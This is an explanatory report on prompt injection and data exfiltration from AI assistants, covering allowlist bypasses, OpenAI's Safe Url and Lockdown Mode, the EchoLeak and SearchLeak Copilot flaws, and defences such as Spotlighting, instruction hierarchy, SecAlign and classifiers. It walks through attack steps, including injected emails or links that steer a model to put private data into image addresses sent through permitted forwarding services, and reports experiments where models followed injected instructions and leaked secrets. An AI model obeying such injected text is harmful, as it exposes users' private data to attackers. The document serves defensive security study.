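In several cases collected by Willison in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, data could leave through a permitted address. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms anyone can create. An attacker could therefore use the text of one email to send the contents of dozens of others to their own form. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, could contact only listed sites, but the list included Anthropic's own service, where the attacker could also have an account. Google's Bard had a similar weakness in 2023. *EchoLeak* (2025) records that the Microsoft 365 Copilot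 flaw of the same name also relied on a permitted address.

Lists also go out of date. Salesforce's policy for its AI agents still listed a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted sites.

Some trusted sites forward visitors to other addresses, so an application that checks only the first address may approve a request that ends up at an attacker's server. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's earlier check by using forwarding links on an approved site.

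Permitting particular addresses rather than whole sites reduces these risks. Kokatsu describes a content security policy that can do this in *Piloting Edge Copilot*, a conference talk about the assistant in Microsoft's browser. This suits a company that knows every image its page will need, but a general chatbot has to open pages that nobody could have listed in advance.

### How OpenAI's public-address index works

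OpenAI published its current approach on 28 January 2026, along with a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Instead of asking whether a site is reputable, the check asks whether the exact address was already public. It works in four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds in an index. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
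2. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image on its own, the application looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the index contains the address, the application loads it.
4. If it does not, the application either tells the model to try another site or warns the user, who can then decide whether to open the address.

The defence works because the crawler has no access to users' conversations. Suppose Ana tells ChatGPT her telephone number and an injected instruction makes the model put it into an address. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded that address, so the application will not load it automatically, even if it belongs to a famous site. A public page on an obscure site will load automatically if the crawler has recorded its address.

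OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* confirms that small leaks remain possible, although Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement.

In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) named this defence Safe Url. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the trained model refuses, and that Safe Url is for cases where the model has been persuaded. It also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources. Searches need a check because a search query also sends text to another party.

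The check covers only data inside an address. OpenAI states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or prevent the page from containing harmful instructions. A public page can pass the check and still inject instructions into the model that reads it.

Its weakest step is probably the warning. The message states that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, but the user still has to judge the address. Most unknown addresses are harmless. Suppose the index lacks 2% of a million requested addresses, and 20 of the missing ones contain stolen data. If every missing address led to a warning, users would see 20,000 warnings, and 19,980 of them (99.9%) would be false alarms. OpenAI argues against strict site lists by saying that frequent warnings train people to click through them, and the same argument applies to its own warnings. Telling the model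 to find another source avoids this problem when another source will do.

Rehberger's more ordinary concern is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or may forget to use it in a new feature. It is worth taking seriously because apps have come out without the 2023 check.

### Alternatives to the index

Anthropic limits which addresses Claude's web tool can open, based on where each address came from. At the tool's developer launch in September 2025, Claude could open an address that had already appeared in the conversation, such as one from the user or a search result, but not one it had composed itself. This rule needs no index of the web, because the application can compare the requested address with the text it already has. The protection depends on which text counts as a valid source. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had extracted a user's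 name, home city and employer through an exception that let Claude follow links in pages it had already opened. Anthropic removed the exception.

An application can also block all external images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) states that its assistant Gemini does not render images from external addresses. This closes the image route completely, even for addresses on trusted sites, without having to judge whether an address is safe. The drawback is that Gemini cannot show a picture from the web in this way even when the user wants one.

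Links are harder to give up than images. Gemini uses Google's Safe Browsing service and other signals to identify and remove suspicious links, which keeps useful links but depends on recognising the bad ones. Willison reported that in January 2024 Amazon fixed a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by preventing it from outputting any links. Users who want to check the assistant's sources then have to find them without a link.

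The index would be a poor choice for the parcel company even if OpenAI offered it. Ana's tracking link is unique to her parcel, so no public crawler should have recorded it, and the application would warn her about a link she needs. But the company knows which links and images its replies require. Its own code can build the tracking link from the parcel record and the map's address from the depot number, and the page can discard any address the model writes. A content security policy that allows images only from the map service would provide a second barrier if that code contained a mistake. ChatGPT cannot work this way because its users expect it to find pages that OpenAI does not already know about.

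### Lockdown Mode

Safe Url still lets ChatGPT send live requests to known addresses. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes most of the ways ChatGPT can send such requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations' accounts, including enterprise and education plans. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to smaller business accounts that manage their own subscriptions.

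OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists its effects as follows.

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies and cannot fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
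| Files | ChatGPT cannot download them for analysis but can use those the user uploads |
| Memory, conversation sharing and use of chats for training | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change to network access |

Saved copies of web pages protect data because the request for a page stays inside OpenAI's network. The outside site never receives the address or any data the model has put in it. But a saved copy can be out of date, so a user asking about this morning's news may get yesterday's page.

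How Lockdown Mode treats connected apps depends on the account. On personal and smaller business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and actions that change something in them if either conflicts with its protections. ChatGPT's finance and shopping features are unavailable. In workspaces managed by an organisation, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app and action, and administrators choose which ones remain.

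OpenAI advises those administrators to consider who could see the result of an action. If an assistant adds a comment to a page that outsiders can read, the comment can carry data out just as a web address can. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out, but it gives the model more data that could leak. OpenAI recommends against any use of untrusted apps in Lockdown Mode, even to read. A read request also sends information to whoever runs the app.

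For example, an administrator could let the manager's inbox assistant read mail but not send it. The stranger's email could still distort the summary, but it could not make the assistant forward the finance figures by email. On a personal account, the manager might have to give up live access to the inbox, and the assistant could no longer do its main job.

OpenAI says the setting "does not prevent prompt injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes", so a hostile instruction in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. OpenAI also does not guarantee that no data will escape, since enabled apps and undiscovered flaws may leave a route open. The Hacker News reported that a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview was one such route until OpenAI patched it.

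Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and do not rely on another AI system that an attacker might also deceive. He thinks the routes by which data leaves are the easiest part of such a leak to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. The stricter option is weak evidence for this, because a company could add one even if its defaults were already robust. OpenAI gives better evidence in its own announcement, where it concedes that the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks of some network features.

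OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as "not necessary for most users" and intends it for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, argued that the loss of function is worthwhile for people at higher risk. But how much a user loses depends on the task as much as on the person. A lawyer who uploads a confidential contract and asks for a summary needs neither live browsing nor images, so loses almost nothing. The same lawyer researching recent court decisions would lose deep research and might get outdated pages. With a personal account, the lawyer can leave Lockdown Mode on by default and switch it off for a separate research chat that doesn't contain the contract.

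## How the two flaws combine: the Microsoft 365 Copilot cases

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files, calendars and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, and it can read whatever the person asking is allowed to read. But two flaws, EchoLeak in 2025 and SearchLeak in 2026, let an outsider obtain an employee's data without logging in. In both, a prompt injection made the model put private data into an image's address, and faults in output handling allowed the request for that image to be sent.

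### EchoLeak from report to disclosure

EchoLeak required only one email, which anyone could send. The employee who received it did not have to open it or click on anything, so researchers call the attack zero-click. The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Anything in Copilot's context could then leak, including the conversation so far and any internal files it had retrieved for the answer.

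Aim Labs, the research group at security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Aim Labs published its findings and Microsoft published advisory CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

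Nobody has reported malicious use. In an assessment dated three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" (GCVE, 2025). According to Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia does not explain how Microsoft checked. Customers could hardly have checked for themselves, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image in an answer to a genuine question.

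The symposium paper *EchoLeak* calls this the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". That is doubtful, because Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists fourteen earlier leaks of the same kind, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile source or could extract only tightly restricted data.

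### Three layers and what each assumed

The symposium paper, which relies on public information and no experiments, names three layers that should have stopped the attack.

The first was a classifier, a model trained to recognise injections before they reach Copilot's main model. It relied on hostile text looking different from ordinary correspondence. But office email consists largely of requests, and a request may be hostile because of who sent it and whose data it concerns, not how it reads. Ravia adds that good examples of real injections are scarce, which makes such a classifier hard to train.

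The second layer was a filter that removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's replies. Copilot writes in Markdown, a notation with several ways of marking links and images, and the filter missed some that the display software recognised. In principle, the fix is to have the display software interpret the reply first and check the links it finds, or to display only a short list of approved marks.

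The third layer was a content security policy, which limited requests to approved sites but did not control where those sites sent the data next. One approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request, and so passed the data on. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. The service was a second confused deputy, because anyone who supplied an address could use its approved status. Microsoft could fix this kind of flaw by removing such services from the approved list or restricting what they fetch.

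If each layer independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get through all three. But an attacker who has found a link format that the filter ignores gets past the filter every time, and the approved service works just as reliably. Against an attacker who has both, the three layers are no better than the classifier alone, which would let through one attempt in ten.

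In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison criticises an article in The Economist for recommending that AI engineers overbuild, as Victorian engineers did because they could not trust their iron. He objects that an attacker will find even a 1% chance of success. Unlike a load on a bridge, an attacker searches for the weakest point. Redundant layers would still have worked here if one of them had been complete. A content security policy that permitted no forwarding service would have stopped the zero-click leak even with both other layers broken, although an employee could still have clicked a link.

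The symposium paper also proposes a "hard separation" of trusted and untrusted text, and suggests putting tags around external content and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. This separation is soft because it depends on the model complying, and such tags did not stop Deep and colleagues' attacker. The paper's stronger suggestion is to answer from internal sources by default and use external mail only when the user asks for it. Its theoretical assessment of mitigations rates neither measure as enough to stop the data from leaving.

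### "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs coined this term for what the email did after Copilot retrieved it. Ravia defines it as instructions from untrusted input making the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares this to a program with few privileges using a more privileged program to reach resources it cannot access itself, which describes the confused deputy problem.

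Ravia argues for a separate name because precise names help engineers build precise defences. "Buffer overflow" covers a large family of memory flaws, and naming one branch, the stack overflow, helped produce a check designed for it. Willison (2025) comments on Ravia's article in a piece with the same title, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and sees the familiar mixing of trusted and untrusted tokens rather than a new pattern.

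The term describes something a defender could check, an instruction from one source acting on data from another, but it is too broad as a definition of wrongdoing. Suppose a customer emails the manager to ask when an order will ship, and the manager has Copilot draft an answer. The outside email has directed the model to the internal delivery schedule without the manager's explicit agreement, yet Copilot is doing its job. The harm would come from sending the schedule to someone who isn't allowed to have it. A workable rule therefore has to cover both where the instruction came from and where the data is going.

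The definition also excludes Viktor's case, because he is the user and fully consents to the model's search for Ana's record. The older term, "confused deputy", covers both his case and EchoLeak. Aim Labs has an interest in the newer term because the company offers a guardrail against scope violations.

### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a second way to get data out of Copilot, through its enterprise search page. Microsoft had already repaired the flaw when Varonis, a security company, published its account on 15 June 2026. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), records no exploitation and requires no action from customers.

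The employee had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it. The attack then combined three weaknesses. First, search terms in the link reached the model as a prompt, and Copilot acted on them without the employee typing anything. A page can avoid this by putting the terms in the search box and waiting for the user to submit them.

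The other two were familiar web flaws. Copilot neutralized the HTML in its reply only after the reply was complete, but the browser displayed the text as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. Programmers call this a race condition, and the fix is to neutralize each piece of the reply before the browser displays it. The other web flaw was that the content security policy allowed requests to Bing, and a Bing service would fetch outside addresses. Varonis considers all three necessary. Without the injection, an attacker could not have put hostile markup into the reply, and fixing either web flaw would have stopped the data from leaking.

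EchoLeak's injection arrived in a retrieved document (*d* in the notation of Damianakis and Psounis), while SearchLeak's arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request (*u*). Even a model that perfectly distinguished a user's instructions from retrieved content would have followed SearchLeak's injection, because the application presented the attacker's text as the employee's request.

Microsoft rated both flaws critical, but its numerical scores differ widely.

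| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| National Vulnerability Database score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Loss of confidentiality, per Microsoft | High | High |
| User has to act, per Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Effect reaches beyond the vulnerable component, per Microsoft | Yes | No |

The database's score for SearchLeak comes from The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft's scores differ partly because SearchLeak required a click, and partly because of judgements about scope and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. The lower score is therefore poor evidence that Copilot had become safer, since a successful attack could again expose anything the employee could read.

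### What had changed since EchoLeak

In July 2025, weeks after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft wrote that when it repairs a reported flaw it also looks for variants and protects against the general class. The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published that year already included Bing. EchoLeak had shown that one forwarding service on such a list can defeat it, and a year later SearchLeak did the same through Bing's. A review of the general class, as Microsoft described, would have checked every permitted site for forwarding services, though Ravia's list does not prove that anyone could have misused Bing's in 2025.

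Most of the visible changes concern incoming text. Microsoft connected Copilot's injection detection to its Defender security product to show customers' security staff attempts they previously couldn't see. Defender also gained a filter that quarantines emails containing injections before they reach a mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that the filter entered public preview in July 2026 and is on by default for customers with the more expensive Defender plan. Copilot can also read shared mailboxes the user has access to, and the article recommends licensing any that receive outside mail.

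A second, blunter control lets administrators stop Copilot from basing its answers on any email from outside domains, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains. It applies whether or not a message is hostile, and it covers mail that arrived before the administrator switched it on. It is off by default, according to itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, which reproduces an early version of Microsoft's notice. The preview was due in June 2026. By November, Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) listed general availability for June 2027.

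The rule would have kept the EchoLeak email out of the context, but it would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose injection was in a link that could reach the employee through any messaging service. In June 2026, the model still processed instructions and data as one sequence, with the employee's full permissions.

### The lethal trifecta as an argument

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. His argument runs as follows:

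1. A model may follow instructions in any text it reads.
2. An attacker whose text reaches the model may therefore steer it.
3. A steered model that can read private data and send data out can be made to do both.
4. An assistant with all three capabilities is therefore open to data theft.

Willison advises removing one of the three capabilities. His argument shows only that the three together are sufficient for the risk, while his advice depends on each one being necessary. If theft were also possible with two, removing the third would achieve nothing. For theft by injection, it is plausible almost by definition that all three are necessary, because the attacker needs private data to steal, text that steers the model, and a way to receive the data.

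The conclusion applies only to data theft. An injection that deletes a mailbox does not need a way to send data out, and Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes that the trifecta leaves out such risks, some of which are worse than theft.

It applies most strongly to people who assemble their own assistants. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route the data takes out, but no vendor controls which tools a user combines. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, makes combining them easy. One tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had all three capabilities by itself, since it could read public comments from strangers, open private code, and publish text.

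### The trifecta applied to four cases

Each capability depends on who the attacker is, because data that must be kept from one person may belong to another. The table shows what the attacker has in each case. In the last row, Viktor emails the parcel company's support address, and the assistant retrieves his email while answering Ana.

| Case | Private data | Attacker's text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
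| EchoLeak | Employee's mail and files | Email from outside | Image request through a permitted service |
| SearchLeak | Employee's mail and files | Search terms in a link | Image request through Bing |
| Viktor's chat | Ana's record | Viktor's own message | The reply to Viktor |
| Viktor's email in Ana's chat | Ana's record | Retrieved support email | Image address written by the model |

Both Copilot cases fit Willison's principle, but they also show how hard it is to apply. Copilot could not send email on its own, its output filter removed outside links, and its policy restricted images. A careful reviewer in 2024 might have wrongly concluded that Copilot lacked the third capability, a way to send data out. Removing a capability prevents theft only if the removal is complete, and a reviewer can miss a route that nobody has discovered yet.

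The trifecta covers Viktor's chat only if "a way out" means anything that reaches the attacker, including the assistant's reply. Most developers would not count a reply to a logged-in customer as external communication. By that definition the parcel assistant lacks the third capability and should be safe, yet it gives Viktor Ana's address. Under the broader definition, every chatbot has both an attacker's text and a way out whenever the user is the attacker, and the company can't remove either without closing the chat. It can only remove the private data, by limiting the context in Viktor's chat to what he is allowed to read.

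The same restriction would not protect Ana in the last case, because her own record belongs in her own chat. The company can instead limit retrieval to help pages and emails she wrote, which excludes Viktor's text, or have its own code build every link and image, which stops them from carrying her data out. It therefore needs different fixes for the attacks Viktor makes as a user and those he makes by email.

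### Whether a useful assistant can give one up

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Within one session, an assistant should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. An assistant that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as with a person's approval. Because the third property includes changing something, the rule also covers the deleted mailbox, which the trifecta omits.

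Meta uses an email assistant as its example, and each choice would limit what such an assistant could do with the manager's inbox. Without private data, it could not read the inbox, so that option suits test environments. Without untrustworthy input, it could read only mail from trusted senders. A manager whose work is mostly internal might accept this, but one who deals with customers would lose the summaries that matter most. Trusted senders also forward strangers' messages, so the sender's address does not prove who wrote the text.

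A summarising assistant loses the least by giving up its ability to send data out. A summary can tell the manager what arrived today without outside images or clickable links. Copilot already requires the user to approve and send any email it drafts. If its replies had also contained nothing that could trigger an outside request, neither EchoLeak nor SearchLeak would have worked, whatever the model had read.

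In some tasks, an assistant can have different properties at different times. Meta's example is an assistant that gathers material from the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets that access. Injected text may still be in the context, but the assistant can no longer send anything. This works for an internal report, but not when the assistant has to email the result to a customer.

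An assistant that answers customers' emails from internal files, unsupervised and around the clock, needs all three at once. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits such background tasks poorly, because asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Requiring approval also protects less than removing a capability, because a manager with sixty drafts to approve may confirm one that contains the finance figures without reading it.

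## Filters and trained resistance to injected instructions

When an assistant needs access to private data, text from strangers, and a way to send its answers, the risk of a leak depends heavily on how often the model obeys instructions in that text. Researchers and AI companies have tried to make this rarer by marking untrusted text, training models to give it less authority, and screening it before the model reads it. Damianakis and Psounis observe that the developers of these defences present them as mitigations rather than fixes, which fits the view that prompt injection may have no complete solution.

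### Marking untrusted text

In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Spotlighting, which changes how untrusted text looks so that the model can recognise it. The simplest version puts a marker before and after the text. Another puts a character between the words, so a line from the parcel company's help pages would reach the model as "Parcels^may^arrive^a^day^late". The most thorough version encodes the whole text, which the model has to decode as it reads. In every version the system prompt describes the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.

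Placing markers only at the start and end of a long email leaves the middle looking just like the developer's own words. Inserting a character between all the words marks the source of each one. Encoding the email distinguishes it even more clearly from the developer's words, but weaker models make decoding mistakes and then answer the user badly.

Hines and colleagues tested Spotlighting on the GPT models of the time. Breitinger and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. They also repeat the original paper's caveat that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it.

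An application can avoid this by choosing a new marker for every request. A random string of six lower-case letters has about 309 million (26⁶) possible values, so an outsider will almost never guess it. That prevents forged boundaries, but the model may still obey text inside genuine boundaries, as it did when Deep and colleagues put tags around the user's messages.

### Training a priority among instructions

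In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a different approach in "The Instruction Hierarchy." They trained the model to rank instructions by source, so the ranking no longer depended on a reminder in the system prompt.

Damianakis and Psounis summarise how several vendors now rank sources of instructions. The model developer's safety rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the application developer's prompt and the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents, most tool results and text quoted in a user's message have no authority, so a hostile paragraph that Ana pastes into her chat should not gain her authority. Vendors disagree about some ranks, such as that of the assistant's earlier replies.

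Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training example. In the first, the instructions were compatible, and the model learned to follow them all. For example, if the system prompt limits the assistant to deliveries and Ana asks for an answer in French, the assistant should answer her delivery question in French. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the model learned to reply as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent.

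Let C be a context without the conflicting text, C′ the same context with it, and y the reply to C. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log P(y | C′)

The loss is small when the model is likely to give the same reply, y, with or without the conflicting text. For example, raising the probability of y from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.11.

The original test used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Robustness improved by up to 63%, and the model became better at resisting kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had left out of its training. The training also made it refuse some harmless requests.

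The model was trained to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. This works for the manager's inbox assistant, which should summarise a stranger's email without obeying it. It works less well when Ana asks the assistant to take her through the steps on the returns help page, because those steps are also instructions. The ranking also depends on the application labelling each text correctly, which Copilot failed to do in SearchLeak.

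### Separate channels and fine-tuning

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, combines marking with training. The application sends its instruction and its data separated by reserved tokens. Ordinary code deletes these tokens from the data, so an outsider cannot forge the boundary. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples whose data sometimes contained an extra instruction. The target reply always answered only the application's instruction.

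StruQ was the closest researchers had come to the parameterised query, but a StruQ model still processes the instructions and the data as one sequence. It has learned to treat them differently, and may do so imperfectly. In the original tests, on two small open models, simple handwritten injections almost always failed, but injections optimised by computer against the model often succeeded.

SecAlign, from a team that Chen also led, kept the two parts and changed the training objective. StruQ teaches the model only to produce the right reply. SecAlign pairs that reply with a bad one, which obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer the good one:

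d = β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))]

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ))

P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and the constant β sets how far P may move from P₀. At the start, P and P₀ are identical, so d is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the good reply more likely and the bad one less likely until d reaches 4, the loss falls to about 0.02. Chen and colleagues reported attack success rates below 10% for a range of injections, including some much more sophisticated than those in the training data.

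A later test suggests that this resistance does not carry over well to assistants with tools. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a SecAlign model a confidential value and let it make requests to outside addresses. To confirm that the defence was set up properly, they first tried a standard injection of the kind SecAlign is built to stop. The undefended model obeyed it in 20 of 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. The SecAlign model leaked the value in 32.5% of trials with other injections designed to make it send the value out.

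In the same experiment, the undefended model leaked in 38.8% of trials with a separate channel for data and in 21.2% without one. This difference doesn't establish that separate channels make leaks more likely, because Rahman and Kim ran each arrangement only once, and two runs of an identical set-up elsewhere in their study differed by about 13 percentage points. No arrangement of this kind brought the leak rate near zero. Rahman and Kim fairly point out that SecAlign's training covers text tasks, so they were using it outside the conditions it was designed for.

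Meta SecAlign followed in 2025, with weights that anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can install it without asking a provider, and independent researchers can test it. Attackers can also download it and practice injections against it in private.

### Classifiers

Classifiers, such as the one that EchoLeak evaded, leave the main model unchanged. Most turn a text x into a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if

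score(x) ≥ t

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more injections and also flags more harmless text. PromptShield, which Dennis Jacob and colleagues published in 2025, is a detector of this type. They concentrated on how many injections it catches when false alarms are very rare, since an application screens far more harmless text than hostile text.

DataSentinel, from Yupei Liu and colleagues in 2025, gives a separate model a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a code, followed by the suspect text. It passes the text if the model returns the code and flags it otherwise, because something in the text has probably diverted the model. The detecting model therefore has to be easy to divert, which is the opposite of what a developer wants from the main model. Liu and colleagues trained it against a simulated attacker that looked for injections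 that would hijack the application while still letting the detector return the code. Training then made the detector sensitive to those injections.

Like other defences that look for instructions, DataSentinel passes a text that only makes a false claim, as Breitinger and colleagues point out.

Damianakis and Psounis also list detectors that monitor the main model itself, including TaskTracker, which uses its activations, and Attention Tracker, which uses its attention. As with AREA, only whoever runs the model can use them.

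A general-purpose model can also act as a classifier. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether a page contained an instruction to pass on a secret. It flagged all 80 hostile pages in one set and none of the clean ones, although the larger GPT-4o often followed the instructions in such pages while summarising them. Detecting an injected instruction seems easier here than resisting it, but the classifier's prompt also specified exactly what to look for, so Rahman and Kim call its perfect score an upper bound.

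They then gave the acting model a similar advantage, with a longer confidentiality rule that named the forbidden behaviours and ended with a ban on disclosure in any form. Leaks fell from 31.9% to none in 120 trials. When they removed the general ban and kept the specific ones, leaks rose to 48.8%. One phrase can change the leak rate this much, and a developer can't know which phrase will matter next, so this defence is hard to rely on.

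### How rare attacks produce false alarms

Suppose the parcel company screens 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are hostile, with a classifier that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. If the company blocks everything the classifier flags, it leaves 9,999 harmless inputs unanswered to stop 99 attacks. If staff review the alarms at one a minute, they need 168 hours, and they may stop reading carefully after a hundred false alarms in a row.

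Some applications will receive fewer than one hostile input in 10,000. The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found about one injection per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, a million web pages would contain about ten injections, and the same classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each injection it caught.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. If a stricter setting flags only 0.01% of harmless text and catches 60% of injections, the company gets 60 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Staff can review these in an afternoon, but 40 attacks reach the model instead of one. Which setting is better depends on what the assistant can do if it follows an injected instruction.

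A developer also needs an accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate, which small tests cannot provide. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

### Tests that adapt to the defence

The low attack success rates in the original papers mostly come from attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including Spotlighting, StruQ, Meta SecAlign and DataSentinel. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Rahman and Kim found in August 2026 that models that refused openly worded injections often obeyed others that had the same effect but were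 presented differently.

In a fixed test, defenders can keep adjusting a defence until the known attacks fail. Real attackers can adapt to the defence once it is in place, so a score on a fixed test is best read as an upper limit on the defence's effectiveness.

Finished products can resist injected instructions better than the models inside them. Rahman and Kim tried some of their pages on ChatGPT, using their own account and an invented secret, and it leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. Through OpenAI's developer interface, GPT-4o had followed instructions in the same kinds of page up to 100% of the time. They could not tell why the results differed, but ChatGPT may have used another model, a stricter system prompt or a classifier. With 48 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%, and they did not test connected services such as email.

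### What recent models resist

OpenAI and Anthropic report injection results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives matching figures for the older generation, with 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

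Astra's failure rate of 0.21% is about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but not every GPT-6 model improved as much. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which imply a failure rate of 2.87%, nearly fourteen times Astra's. A developer who chose GPT-6 Sol on the assumption that all GPT-6 models resist injection equally well would get much less protection than Astra's score suggests.

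Anthropic's published results vary even more with the setting. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For adaptive attacks in coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

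| Model | Results published | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, by attempt 200, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, by attempt 200, with safeguards | 57.1% |
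| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Indirect attacks, average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Indirect attacks, average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The table covers earlier versions of both lines, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Its rates can't be used to rank the two companies, because they used different attackers and tasks, and some rates count single attempts while others count whole series of attempts.

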